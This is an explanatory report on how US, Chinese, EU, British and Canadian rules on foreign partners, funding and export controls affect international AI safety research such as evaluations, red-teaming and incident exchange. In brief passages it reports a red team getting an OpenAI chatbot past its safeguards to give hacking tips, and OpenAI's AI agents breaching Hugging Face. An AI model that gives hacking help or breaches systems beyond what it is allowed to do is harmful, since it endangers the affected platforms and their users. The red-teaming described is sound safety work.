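# How research localization requirements affect international collaboration on AI safety science

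## What research localization means and which AI safety work crosses borders

A research localization rule requires research to take place in a given country, requires that country's nationals or institutions to do it, or bars named foreign partners from it. Governments have applied such rules to weapons research for decades and now apply them to artificial intelligence, including AI safety science, the research on how to measure, prevent and respond to harm from AI systems. Much of that research has to cross borders because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, some of the government institutes that test them are in Britain, Canada and Singapore, and a model has the same flaws wherever people use it. How much a localization rule hinders this work depends on what the rule restricts and what researchers need to send abroad.

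### Three kinds of rule

The mildest kind of localization requirement is the domestic-research mandate, under which a funder or agency must prefer work done at home. An example would be a law that obliged a research council to spend its AI budget in national laboratories. Governments often get a similar effect without a mandate by funding domestic research. UKRI, the British public research funder, first planned one AI research lab at £40 million and has expanded the plan to two labs at up to £60 million. The programme does not bar foreign partners.

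A funding nationality rule makes a grant depend on the country or institution of the people it pays or their collaborators. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that its money may not fund research with restricted entities, which are organisations on certain government lists, according to *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

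A security restriction limits access to people, places, data or technology on national security grounds. For example, a government laboratory might let only citizens into the room where it tests models.

These categories overlap. The NSF cites national security as the reason for its policy, so the policy is also a security restriction. The label "funding nationality rule" is still useful because the policy applies through the grant, and therefore only to researchers who take it.

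Data localization laws and export controls on goods are easy to confuse with research localization. Data localization laws fix where someone must store or process data, for instance by keeping hospital records on domestic servers. They can spoil a joint study, but they apply regardless of the researcher's nationality. Export controls on goods restrict what a seller may ship. The latest American example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. (The rule throughout uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which a presidential order has substituted for "AI" in US government usage.) It does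 not stop a professor in Boston from writing a paper with a professor in Beijing.

In its interim final rule on remote GPU access, BIS deleted the export-control entry for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry dated from January 2025, and the government never enforced it. The deletion matters for safety research because weights that a company gives to a foreign tester no longer have their own control category, though other parts of the regulations may still apply to them.

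### Deemed exports and the fundamental research exclusion

Export law also covers knowledge, so it restricts who may take part in research. A person in the United States who shows controlled technology to a foreigner has legally exported it to that foreigner's country. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that this is a deemed export and requires a licence beforehand. US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees are exempt. *Deemed Export*, staff guidance from the US accelerator laboratory SLAC, interprets "showing" broadly to include reading a specification, talking or writing about the technology, and hands-on training.

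US export rules define nationality in two ways. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most civilian technology with military uses, consider only a foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The arms-export regulations (ITAR) consider every country of past or present citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the EAR and both Chinese and Canadian under ITAR.

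Most academic work is exempt from these controls under the fundamental research exclusion. Technology or software that arises from fundamental research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists normally publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial secrecy or national security (section 734.8 of the regulations, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*).

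The exclusion covers the results of a project, not controlled technology used in it. If a company lends a university team a controlled tool, a foreign student on the team may still need a licence to see it. The exclusion also lapses when someone decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary. A sponsor may check a draft for its own proprietary information before publication, so an AI company that gives academics access to a model can review their paper for trade secrets. A right to withhold embarrassing findings would go beyond the review allowed.

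Localization rules that limit who may join a project can remove its results from the fundamental research exclusion, at least for a time. *Fundamental research exclusion exemption*, guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, allows the exclusion only if the researchers have accepted no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. The regulation is more lenient for government-funded work, which qualifies once the researchers have satisfied every government control and are free to publish.

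When research loses the exclusion, somebody has to work out whether it needs a licence. *Resources for SRAs*, a University of South Florida guide for research administrators, points out that the arms-export version of the exclusion is tighter still and applies only to work at accredited American universities and colleges.

### What each activity has to move

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Two countries that want to build a common science of evaluation have to exchange methods, test questions and results. The methods are easy to share across borders. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government AI institutes. The guidance covers the settings under which a model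 produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's full ability. If two institutes differ on any of these, their scores are not comparable. All of this guidance can be published, and it fits well within the fundamental research exclusion.

Test questions are harder to share. Once a question is public, it can end up in training data, and then a right answer proves little. Questions about pathogens or cyberattacks may also teach readers something dangerous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose position AISI summarises on the same page, argues for as much transparency as possible combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. This advice is sensible, but it means that tests for the gravest harms are the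 least likely to qualify for an exclusion that depends on publication.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the weakness. The testers need access to the model, and the developer needs their findings, usually over several rounds. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes this work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's red team broke through the safeguards on the newest chatbot from OpenAI, an American company, in about six hours and got it to provide hacking tips. The team sends such results to the company, which attempts a repair and reports back. The head of the team, Xander Davies, is an American who works for the British government. A British rule that reserved the work for British citizens would exclude him.

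The tester and the company have good reason to keep red-teaming findings private until the company fixes the vulnerability, since criminals could use a working attack before then. So these findings, too, are often outside the exclusion at first.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Incident exchange is the sharing of reports on these events, which must arrive quickly to be useful and often contain confidential information, such as the victim's name, an unrepaired flaw or details of the company's systems. After OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI brought in outside organisations of its own choosing to investigate. One of them was the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A standing official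 system in the United States is at an earlier stage. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned the official Emil Michael to establish incident reporting mechanisms.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

Companies hold the models, so they do much of the testing and decide which outsiders get early access. Britain's AISI is unusually large for a government effort. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release, and it informs the British and allied governments about emerging risks.

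Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader, and no longer publishes its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) had already relayed reports in June that the administration ordered the halt. Such an order deprives foreign evaluators of American results, but it is not a localization rule because it does not single out foreigners. Anyone measuring the harm done by localization rules therefore has to separate it from the effects of such orders.

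Universities and nonprofits do a large share of the remaining work, often with money from several sources and countries. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, is the best-documented case. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first 60 awards drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies among the funders, and gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for individual grants. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

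Less data is available for China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The research groups are concentrated at universities. If that is right, a foreign rule that lists Chinese universities as restricted entities covers the places where most Chinese safety research happens, whether or not that was the intent.

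Nationality rules affect philanthropy less than any other source of money. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving, an American foundation, supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has since done so. Chen also suspects that the main private donors to AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI, so a fall in AI share prices could shrink this money just when researchers needed it to replace a government grant.

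A grant rule binds only the work that the grant pays for. The NSF's policy does not apply to AISI's red team, a company's own testers, or a nonprofit funded by donations. A partial exception is that senior researchers on an NSF award may not receive research support from restricted entities while the award lasts, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*. This condition applies even to their projects that the NSF does not fund.

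### Forbidding, delaying and deterring

Some rules forbid a collaboration outright, as the NSF's does for work on its grants with restricted entities. Others delay it. Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher must wait for a licence before sharing the technology. How much a delay matters depends on the activity. A paper on how to score a test will usually still be useful after several months, while a report about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting may be worthless after a week.

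A rule can also cause over-compliance, in which people give up collaboration that the rule permits because it is unclear or the penalty for a mistake is high. Under the NSF policy, senior researchers and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. Steptoe warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover triple damages from those who obtain its money by false statements. A university lawyer who is unsure what counts as "research in collaboration with" a listed institution therefore has a strong reason to advise against a harmless joint paper.

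Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to establish. Prohibitions are public and licence applications are dated, but a paper that potential co-authors decided not to write leaves no record. Researchers have to infer deterrence from gaps in publication counts or ask about it in surveys, and both methods leave room for other explanations.

### Allies and rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were coordinating when they signed a statement in Seoul in 2024, while the American and British institutes collaborated on a joint testing exercise. Localization rules apply almost entirely to collaboration, since ministers can sign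 a statement without giving anyone access to a model.

The risks also depend heavily on who the partner is. Bucknall and colleagues list several dangers of safety research with a rival. The work may make models more capable as a side effect, and the rival may gain more from that than the leader does. Tests for weapons-related abilities can expose national security secrets. A hostile partner could plant a backdoor in shared software. Each of these risks is smaller with an ally, but rules written with rivals in mind can still apply to allies. The deemed-export rule covers British visitors as well as Chinese ones, although the need for a licence varies with the technology and the country.

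Researchers also collaborate across political rivalries. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and remained so in 2022, the last year with complete data, though most American safety papers had no foreign author. The two governments had much less contact. AI was first on the agenda of a presidential meeting in 2023, and the governments held a dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024.

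## United States rules on foreign partners in funded research

The United States has no general ban on researchers working with foreigners. Instead, Congress and federal agencies attach conditions to research funding that bind whoever accepts it. For years the best-known condition covered two agencies and one country. In 2025 and 2026, Congress, the Defense Department, the NSF and the White House budget office wrote or proposed much broader conditions, the broadest of which were still unfinished as of 6 December 2026.

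| Rule | Whose money | Partners it excludes | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | NASA and the White House science office | China, in bilateral work | In force |
| Defense Department funding ban | Defense Department research funding for universities | Institutions on the Section 1286 list | In force |
| NSF 26-022 | NSF | Entities on named government lists, and their employees | Not formally in force; guidance still in draft |
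| H.R. 8901 | All federal research awards | Entities on 14 named lists or others like them, and people associated with them | A bill, sent to committee in May |
| Proposed grant rule | All federal grants and similar awards | Whole countries, and covered foreign entities | Congress has blocked it until 11 December |

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has included the Wolf Amendment in its annual spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from funding bilateral collaboration with China. The restriction applies to the two agencies' spending in general, not only to grants, but Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, notes that it does not cover multilateral projects.

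The ban does not apply if a law specifically authorises the activity, or if the agency certifies to Congress in advance that the work carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and involves no official implicated in human rights abuses. The amendment sets no fine, but an agency that ignores it breaks general spending law. In October 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had broken that law by taking part in talks with Chinese officials in May.

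Few AI safety researchers depend on NASA grants, so the Wolf Amendment affects most of them very little. It matters more for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which helps set American AI policy. OSTP could not fund a joint project with China's science ministry on how to test models unless it first obtained an exception, but it could join the same project if several other countries took part.

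Exceptions may help less in practice than the written rules suggest. According to one analysis that Zhang cites, the bureaucracy involved "heavily discourages NASA leadership from proposing US-China projects", however useful they might be. The newer proposals also rely on exceptions.

### The Defense Department's ban

The annual defence authorisation acts restrict the research that the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, can fund. According to a summary by the Association of American Universities, the act for fiscal year 2025 prohibits the department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research in collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and requires it to examine its research awards periodically for compliance. The act for fiscal year 2026 keeps a related prohibition, which restricts funding if an individual receives support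 from a listed institution.

The Section 1286 list names universities and other bodies that the government judges to be part of, or to support, China's military-civil fusion strategy, which uses civilian research to strengthen the armed forces. The department took further action early in 2026, before the NSF did, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which summarises a report in the journal *Science*.

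The statute targets fundamental research, the open work that export law exempts. A professor can therefore satisfy the fundamental research exclusion and still break a funding rule. Before approving a joint paper on AI evaluation, a university has to check what the authors will share and, separately, who is paying and where each author works.

### NSF 26-022

The NSF followed with a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022). The letter bars NSF funding to an organisation for research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees. It also bars "senior/key personnel" from collaborating with a restricted entity on NSF-funded research, holding a position there, or receiving research support from it while the award lasts. Steptoe notes that senior/key personnel generally include anyone the approved proposal identifies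 as such or whose CV it includes, not only the lead researchers.

The ban depends on a researcher's employer, not their citizenship. A Chinese citizen employed by an American university may join an NSF project, but a Canadian employed by a listed university in China may not. Chinese institutions that are not on any list can still be partners. American researchers may work with a restricted entity on a project that the NSF does not fund, provided they take no position or research support from that entity.

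*US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes the NSF's move from case-by-case approval of such projects to a full ban. The NSF reasons that the government has already found these institutions to be a national security or foreign policy concern, so no safeguards around a joint project would be enough. The agency also wants to reduce paperwork for universities by matching the Defense Department's approach.

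The lists don't all measure the same danger, which weakens that argument. The University of California, San Francisco tells its researchers that Congress and the agencies created the lists under different laws and for different purposes, and that the legal restrictions vary from list to list. A ban on selling components to a company is weak evidence that publishing a paper with one of its scientists would do harm.

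#### The lists

The appendix to the letter has 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They come from the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission. The War Department's lists include the Section 1286 list and the Section 1260H list, an annual register of Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

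Sources describe differently how much Chinese science the NSF's ban excludes. In its summary, the Society of Environmental Journalists writes that the ban covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions" and mentions hundreds of leading universities and national laboratories on the lists. Steptoe refers more cautiously to "several prominent Chinese universities" along with research institutes and companies. For AI safety, whether the lists include the universities with active safety groups matters more than the total. If they do, the ban will remove most of the natural partners even if hundreds of other institutions stay available.

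The lists also change. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security and Export Controls* reports that the War Department added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contract research and manufacturing company, to the Section 1260H list in June 2026. The company sued, a federal court blocked enforcement of the designation in August, and the department removed the company from the list in November. Under the NSF's ban, a collaboration with such a company could become unlawful and then lawful again within half a year, so university offices would have to keep checking partners after a project begins.

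#### What counts as collaboration

The July letter does not define "collaboration". Steptoe suggests that universities examine joint publications, visiting scholars, data sharing and multi-institution projects. The NSF's reference to contracts could extend the policy to purchases of standard research tools from a listed company, though Steptoe thinks such purchases may well fall outside it.

AI safety work produces many borderline cases of collaboration. Suppose an NSF-funded team in Michigan publishes a set of test questions and a group at a listed Chinese university runs them on a Chinese model. Downloading a public file is hardly collaboration. If the Chinese group reports a scoring error by email and the Americans correct it, it is less clear whether they are collaborating. If both groups then write up the correction together, they probably are. The work is much the same in each case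 and none of it is secret, but a cautious administrator might stop it at the first email.

The NSF's revised draft of its grant rules has since reduced some of the uncertainty. It uses statutory definitions and ties the ban to specific named lists, changes that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2026) welcomed. The draft also still protects international conferences and exchanges that involve open and reciprocal sharing of scientific information. An American evaluator with an NSF grant could therefore present a testing method at a conference and discuss it with Chinese colleagues. The protection is less helpful to a team that needs to work together on one model for months.

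#### Certification and penalties

An institution must sign the certification that accompanies each proposal, make sure its researchers know about the ban, and find and deal with any forbidden activity before it spends NSF money.

The letter sets no specific penalty. According to Steptoe, agencies in comparable cases have ended awards, disqualified proposals and barred organisations from later funding. The False Claims Act, which carries triple damages, is the larger threat, and a whistleblower may set off an investigation. The Act applies to false certifications that an organisation makes "knowingly", which legally includes recklessness. An honest mistake about a partner's status should not meet this standard, but a university that never checked the lists might struggle to show that its mistake was honest.

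Steptoe advises universities to stop leaving professors to prepare NSF applications on their own, and to send every application through a central review. Steptoe sells help with compliance, but universities still have good reason to follow its advice. Central review would catch forbidden partnerships, though it would also make delays more likely for harmless ones.

According to FASEB, the revised draft would ordinarily require the NSF to send written notice of non-compliance and allow the recipient to correct the problem. The NSF could still suspend or terminate an award immediately to protect "the interest of the government", a phrase that the draft leaves undefined. If a university appealed, the NSF's own Chief Science Officer would make the final decision.

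#### Whether the ban is in force

The restricted-entity ban was not formally in force when FASEB wrote on 24 November 2026. The NSF had said that the ban would begin in fiscal year 2027, together with the new Guidance on Financial Assistance, which will replace its current grant manual. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but the NSF published a revised draft of the guidance on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. That draft still includes the ban. For contracts, the ban depends on a separate acquisition policy.

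The University of South Alabama tells its researchers that the NSF "has already begun incorporating these restrictions into certain award and proposal review processes". This is one university's account, and it does not give the number of proposals affected. If it is accurate, some applicants already face a ban that has no effective date or final wording. Steptoe could not tell from the July letter whether the ban would cover existing awards, although agencies often apply new requirements only to new proposals and some continuations of funding.

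### The House bill

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants to write a similar ban into law for every agency. On 19 May 2026 he introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (H.R. 8901), and the House sent it to its science committee. The bill would prohibit anyone who works under a federal research award from using the money to collaborate on research with a listed entity or with "an individual associated with such an entity".

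The U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 May includes the definition that the NSF's letter lacks. It defines "research collaboration" very broadly, as any activity under a federal research award. Examples include joint projects, co-authorship, the exchange of data or results, access to software, visiting posts and the joint supervision of students, and an agency head may add other arrangements. The Michigan team's email about a scoring error is a doubtful case under the NSF's letter, but it looks like an exchange of research results under the bill.

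The draft names 14 government lists, and a catch-all clause adds any other list that the president or certain cabinet members designate for national security, foreign policy or human rights reasons. Some of the 14 have little to do with research. One concerns goods made with Uyghur forced labour, and another is the FCC's list of risky telecommunications equipment and services. The draft also does not define what makes a person "associated" with an entity, so a former student or an unpaid adjunct might count. The NSF's ban refers to employees, which is easier to check.

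Moolenaar's proposal would allow waivers, which the NSF does not. An agency head could grant one, case by case, if it was necessary to advance national security, or if the collaboration was essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or national security purpose that could not reasonably be achieved without it. The agency would have to tell Congress within 30 days who the partner was and why it granted the waiver. Joint work on preventing AI-assisted attacks could plausibly qualify. But for an ordinary paper on evaluation methods, few officials will want to sign a notice to Congress that names a listed Chinese partner.

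The draft contains no penalty clause and leaves enforcement to guidance that OSTP would write. Its prohibition applies to the use of award funds, and its definition covers activities "conducted as part of a federally funded research award", so a separate project with a listed entity, funded by philanthropic money, would seem to remain lawful. This is somewhat narrower than Zhang's description, in which researchers could not work with a listed entity at all while they held a federal grant.

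The proposal could pass Congress in more than one way. U.S. Congress records list a Senate bill with the same title, S. 4525. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also received similar text in June as a draft amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

### The proposed grant rule

The broadest proposal is *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published on 29 May 2026. It would revise the common rules for federal grants and cooperative agreements. Forty-one agencies and other federal bodies joined the proposal, including the NSF, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs. Most of the rule does not concern foreigners. OMB presents it as a way to stop waste and ensure that every dollar "either improves American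 lives or advances American interests".

#### Covered countries and entities

Section 200.220 contains the ban on partners. It would stop recipients from spending federal money on joint projects, programmes or agreements, with one partner or many, that involve a "covered foreign country" or a "covered foreign entity", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). Zhang gives three groups of covered countries:

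- "countries of particular concern", a phrase that the State Department uses for governments it accuses of severe violations of religious freedom;
- countries that the government considers foreign adversaries;
- countries subject to sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence.

The last group has no obvious boundary. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department science official who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that it could include allies. His example was the limits on semiconductor exports that the Biden administration placed on 17 EU countries in its final days. The government never enforced those limits, which weakens his example. But under this wording, a later export restriction on a friendly country could still make that country's universities forbidden partners, even if the official who wrote the restriction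 never considered research.

#### Domestic first

The proposal would also stop agencies from making awards directly to foreign organisations, though they could still take part as subrecipients or contractors. For example, an American university with an NSF grant for red-teaming could pay a British university to do part of the work, but the British university could not hold the grant itself.

Under Section 200.202(e), on programme design, agencies are to follow a "domestic-first framework" when they plan research and judge applications. According to Zhang, before they approve foreign participation or work abroad, they should consider whether the foreign part offers unique resources that are not reasonably available in the United States, whether it is likely to strengthen American science, and whether the foreign body can do the work as well as an American recipient could.

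This domestic-research mandate applies to allies as much as to rivals. Some AI safety work could pass its tests easily. Britain's AISI, for example, has early access to leading models and a large technical staff, which few American universities can match. A Canadian or Singaporean group with methods similar to an American laboratory's would find it harder to pass, even if its main value lay in checking the American results independently.

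#### Exceptions

A collaboration or a direct foreign award could go ahead if a law expressly authorised it or if a political appointee approved it. The career scientists who run grant programmes could not make exceptions. The appointee might respond quickly to a project with a clear security benefit, but a small grant for joint evaluation research would compete for attention with every other request in the agency. Donovan expects universities to limit their foreign work and to ask for approval only when they must.

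Zhang describes no special penalty in the rule for a forbidden partnership. The usual consequences of breaking a grant condition would apply, and the same proposal would make it easier for agencies to terminate awards. van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, lists among the proposal's changes a power to end active grants at any time based on agency priorities.

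#### How it differs from the Wolf Amendment

OMB cites the Wolf Amendment as a precedent for the proposed rule and complains that the amendment covers only certain agencies. Zhang finds little similarity between the two except that both restrict international collaboration. The amendment covers only bilateral work with China, while the proposed rule would cover both bilateral and multilateral work with many countries.

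The multilateral part would matter most to AI safety science, because much of the work on common standards involves groups of countries. Stand Up for Science warns in its comment to OMB that one researcher from China in a multinational consortium could force every federally funded American to leave it. The other members would probably continue without them, and the United States would lose access to the results. A joint study of evaluation methods with British, Singaporean and Chinese universities would raise this problem.

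The proposed rule is narrower than the Wolf Amendment in one respect, because it governs awards rather than agency spending more generally. Donovan writes that the rule would not affect money that Congress appropriates for ITER, the international fusion reactor, but would affect grants for related research. By the same logic, CAISI's staff could keep testing models with foreign institutes because the government pays them directly, but university researchers who use federal grants to support that testing might not be able to continue.

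#### The threat to the fundamental research exclusion

Stand Up for Science also argues that the rule would "disqualify" federally funded research from the fundamental research exclusion. Research can lose this exclusion if there are limits on who may take part. If export officials agreed, researchers could need a licence to share a project's technology with a foreign colleague, even one from a country the rule did not cover. The group predicts more licence applications, higher costs, longer delays and more work for the Commerce and State Departments, which would have to process the applications.

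This consequence is possible but far from certain, because the export regulation is lenient towards government-funded work that researchers are free to publish. Section 200.220 would restrict partners rather than publication, and it would do so by country and organisation, whereas the guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concerns limits based on citizenship. A lawyer could argue either side, and the same dispute could arise over the NSF's ban. Much of the damage might come before anyone settled the question, because a university that is unsure whether the exclusion applies will often treat the project as controlled.

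### The block in Congress

OMB wanted the rule to take effect by 1 October 2026, but Congress intervened after a large public response. According to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), OMB may not issue or finalise the rule, or a substantially similar one, until after 11 December. The block is in Section 157 of a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which funds the government until the same date. The act passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September. President Trump signed it the next day, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) records.

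These majorities do not prove that Congress objected to the limits on foreign partners. Members who voted no risked a government shutdown, and critics of the rule had many other complaints. In *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*, for example, Kovac emphasises the control political appointees would gain over science funding.

The NSF has retreated further than the law required. Its first draft of the new guidance followed the OMB proposal, but van Deelen reports that the agency has reversed this. FASEB adds that the NSF intends to address such changes only after OMB issues final requirements. The NSF kept the restricted-entity ban, which it had announced on its own authority. FASEB also points out that the revised guidance refers to the government-wide rules on termination without specifying a version, so a final OMB rule could still change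 the terms of NSF awards automatically.

AIBS reports that some other agencies are still writing parts of the OMB rule into their own policies. Section 157 restrains OMB by name, but it is debatable whether it also restrains an agency that adopts the same text independently. AIBS wants Congress to state that the block covers agency actions. In November a coalition of research, university, nonprofit and local government organisations asked Congress to intervene.

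On 6 December, the block on the OMB rule had five days left. In mid-November, Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026) quoted Sam Berger of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, calling for Congress to put "a whole range of guardrails" in the next spending bill. An undated appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. Congress could add a sentence to another stopgap spending bill at the last moment, as it did in the summer. If it does not, OMB may finalise the rule after 11 December, whether or not the government has a budget.

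A court challenge would probably follow, but it might not stop the whole rule. The American Council on Education (2026) notes that OMB wrote each provision to stand separately. For instance, if a judge struck down political appointees' powers over peer review, OMB would want the ban on covered countries to stay in force.

### Non-citizen researchers at NIST

Grant conditions do not govern who may work inside a government laboratory. That question arose in February 2026 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. News reports from Colorado, where NIST has a campus, described a plan to limit foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years at the institute, though many need longer to finish their projects. The reports also described non-citizens losing access to a laboratory outside working hours.

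Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to NIST's acting director that month, saying her staff had confirmed through unnamed sources that the administration had begun to limit the work of foreign-born researchers there. A NIST spokesperson defended the proposed changes as a way to protect American science from theft and abuse. So the institute acknowledged that it was considering restrictions, but the three-year limit came from press reports, not a published rule.

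The reports concerned NIST's laboratories and its visiting and early-career researchers, not CAISI in particular. An institute-wide limit would still apply to CAISI unless NIST exempted it, and losing even a few specialists would weaken a small centre. Replacing them through exchanges with allied institutes would also be hard, because a British or Canadian evaluator seconded to CAISI would be a non-citizen too.

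## Rules in China, Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

The United States mostly restricts research through conditions on grants. China focuses on the data and technology that leave the country, the European Union on who may join the consortia it funds, and Britain on which foreigners may do sensitive research there. Canada's policy is the closest to the American one, because it makes a grant depend on who employs and funds each member of the team.

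### China

Apart from travel limits on some AI researchers, the Chinese rules that matter most to a foreign partner concern data. Under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, and its implementing regulations, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The term covers data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health, so it might well include a file of questions about pathogens. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has 45 working days to decide and can take longer on complicated cases.

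In March 2024 the regulator relaxed the system. Its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows exempt data generated in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. An organisation may assume that its data is not important unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. Evaluation scores and ordinary test questions should therefore be able to leave China without any procedure.

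Incident reports are harder to send abroad because a victim's medical condition is sensitive personal information. Sending even one such record generally requires a standard contract with the foreign recipient or a certification. The Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval.

China has separate controls on technology exports. A government catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence, and "export" includes transfers through technical cooperation. Since 2020, the technologies that need a licence have included some AI techniques, such as voice interfaces and personalised recommendation. Exporters of these restricted technologies must get preliminary approval, which can take 30 working days, before starting substantive negotiations with the foreign side.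 The catalogue probably doesn't cover a method for scoring a chatbot's answers, but it might cover the inner workings of a Chinese voice assistant.

In China, approval for a foreign research partnership depends on the subject and the type of partner, and no single office handles every case. Joint research that uses Chinese human genetic material needs a permit from the health authorities. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, allows only organisations established in China to conduct high-risk and medium-risk biotechnology research, so it is a research localization rule in the strictest sense. A foreign nonprofit without a registered office in China needs a Chinese partner to file its activities with the authorities in advance. Universities and scientific institutes follow separate and usually easier rules, so an American university can often arrange a joint workshop in Beijing more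 easily than an American AI safety charity can.

China's state research money goes to institutions in the country. The standard conditions of the National Key R&D Programme, the main fund for large applied projects, require applicants to be organisations registered on the mainland. Foreign scientists employed by such an organisation can lead projects. A Canadian professor could therefore lead a project if employed at Tsinghua University, but could at most be a partner if employed at the University of Toronto.

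### The European Union

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, now treats China more strictly, partly because of Chinese law. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) cite China's Data Security Law, among other measures, as reasons for concern about the "undesired transfer" of intellectual property. According to Agence Europe's *Horizon Europe*, the Commission adopted the work programme on 11 December 2025, and the EU and its partner countries will invest more than €14 billion through it.

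#### Who may take part

An organisation from anywhere in the world may in principle join a Horizon Europe project. To receive funding, it normally has to be in an EU member state, in a country that has joined the programme by agreement (an associated country), or in one of the low- and middle-income countries on the Commission's list. Britain, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland are associated countries. The United States and China fall into none of these groups. An American university can still join many projects as an unpaid "associated partner", and it can receive money if the call provides for this or the funder considers its participation essential.

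A standard consortium needs three independent organisations in three different countries, with at least one in a member state and the other two in member or associated states. A French, a British and a Canadian university could therefore form one on their own.

#### Strategic calls

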